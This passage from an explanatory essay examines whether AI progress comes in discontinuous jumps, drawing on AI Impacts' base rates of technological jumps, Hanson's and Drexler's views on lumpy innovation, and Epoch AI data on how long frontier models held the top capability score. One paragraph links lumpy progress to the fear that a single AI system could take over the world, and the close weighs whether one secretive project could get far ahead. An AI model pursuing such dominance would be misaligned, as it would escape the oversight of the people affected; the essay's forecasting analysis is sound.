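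| Land speed record | First jet-propelled cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |

The log of ImageNet's winning error fell almost six times as fast in 2012–15 as in 2010–11, a speedup well within the range in this table. Lasting accelerations of that size have happened before, but the table can't show how often, because its cases come from the same hand-picked set.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. If the compute needed for a task halves every 16 months, it falls 180-fold in ten years. To count as a ten-year jump, a method would have to cut compute by that much at once, on top of the normal progress for the time that had passed. In a technology that improves by 1% a year, a gain of about 10% would be enough. The base rate for slow technologies may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

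*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also by AI Impacts, considers whether AI is likely to jump around the time it reaches human level. AI Impacts found no argument that convinced it that a large discontinuity is more likely than the base rate for all technologies would suggest, and it called that rate "extremely low". It described the question as open, since many thinkers disagree.

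One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. Another argument is that a small technical improvement could cross a threshold and become far more valuable. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to about a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly change.

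The base rate estimate looks out of date. When AI Impacts wrote that page, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and was still looking. It later found 88. These came from trends chosen because they were suspected of containing jumps, but many people would choose AI for the same reason.

AI Impacts also said it would raise its estimate if recent AI progress included a substantial discontinuity on a measure people were already trying to improve. Researchers were certainly trying to improve ImageNet scores, but it is uncertain whether AlexNet's jump was large enough to count.

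### Large advances and short leads

A field can advance in lumps without one team dominating it. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* links the fear that a single system will take over the world to a belief in lumpy innovation, and contrasts this with researcher Eric Drexler's argument about how lumpy tasks are. Even if innovation is smooth, a few systems could dominate if most of the work required very general systems.

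Recent language models provide good evidence on how long leads last. An Epoch AI analysis, announced in early July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), measured how long each model held the top score on Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

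A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that already held the lead. The next table lists the models that set a record between August 2025 and April 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Company | Release date | Score | Gain on the previous record | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 42 |
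| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 2.1 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 | – |

The top model changed six times, but the leading company changed only twice, when Google took the lead and when OpenAI regained it 23 days later. OpenAI led for most of this period, so the seven-week median makes the competition between companies look more even than it was.

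Its advantage was small, though. The largest gain in the table, 3.4 points, equals about three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored only 0.3 points less.

Differences this small are not reliable. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, much wider than any gap in the table. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. In the data behind the table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads 161.3 to 161.0, so the order reversed when Epoch AI updated its estimates. A count of lead changes depends partly on such revisions.

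Leads between countries have lasted longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. The gap was similar in May 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, about what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier.

Short leads don't imply smooth progress. OpenAI's o1 was more than a year ahead of the earlier trend, yet it led for only about three months. Other companies quickly built reasoning models, much as other teams had adopted AlexNet's approach within a year. GPT-4 may have led for longer because it was a larger advance, or just because it had fewer serious competitors in 2023.

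In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson argued that for one project to get far ahead, its advance would have to be very lumpy, improve abilities broadly and stay secret for a long time. He thought each of these was rare and the combination rarer still. But the three may not be independent, since a company with a large and broadly useful advance has more reason to keep it secret. Epoch AI's scores are little help here because outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists.
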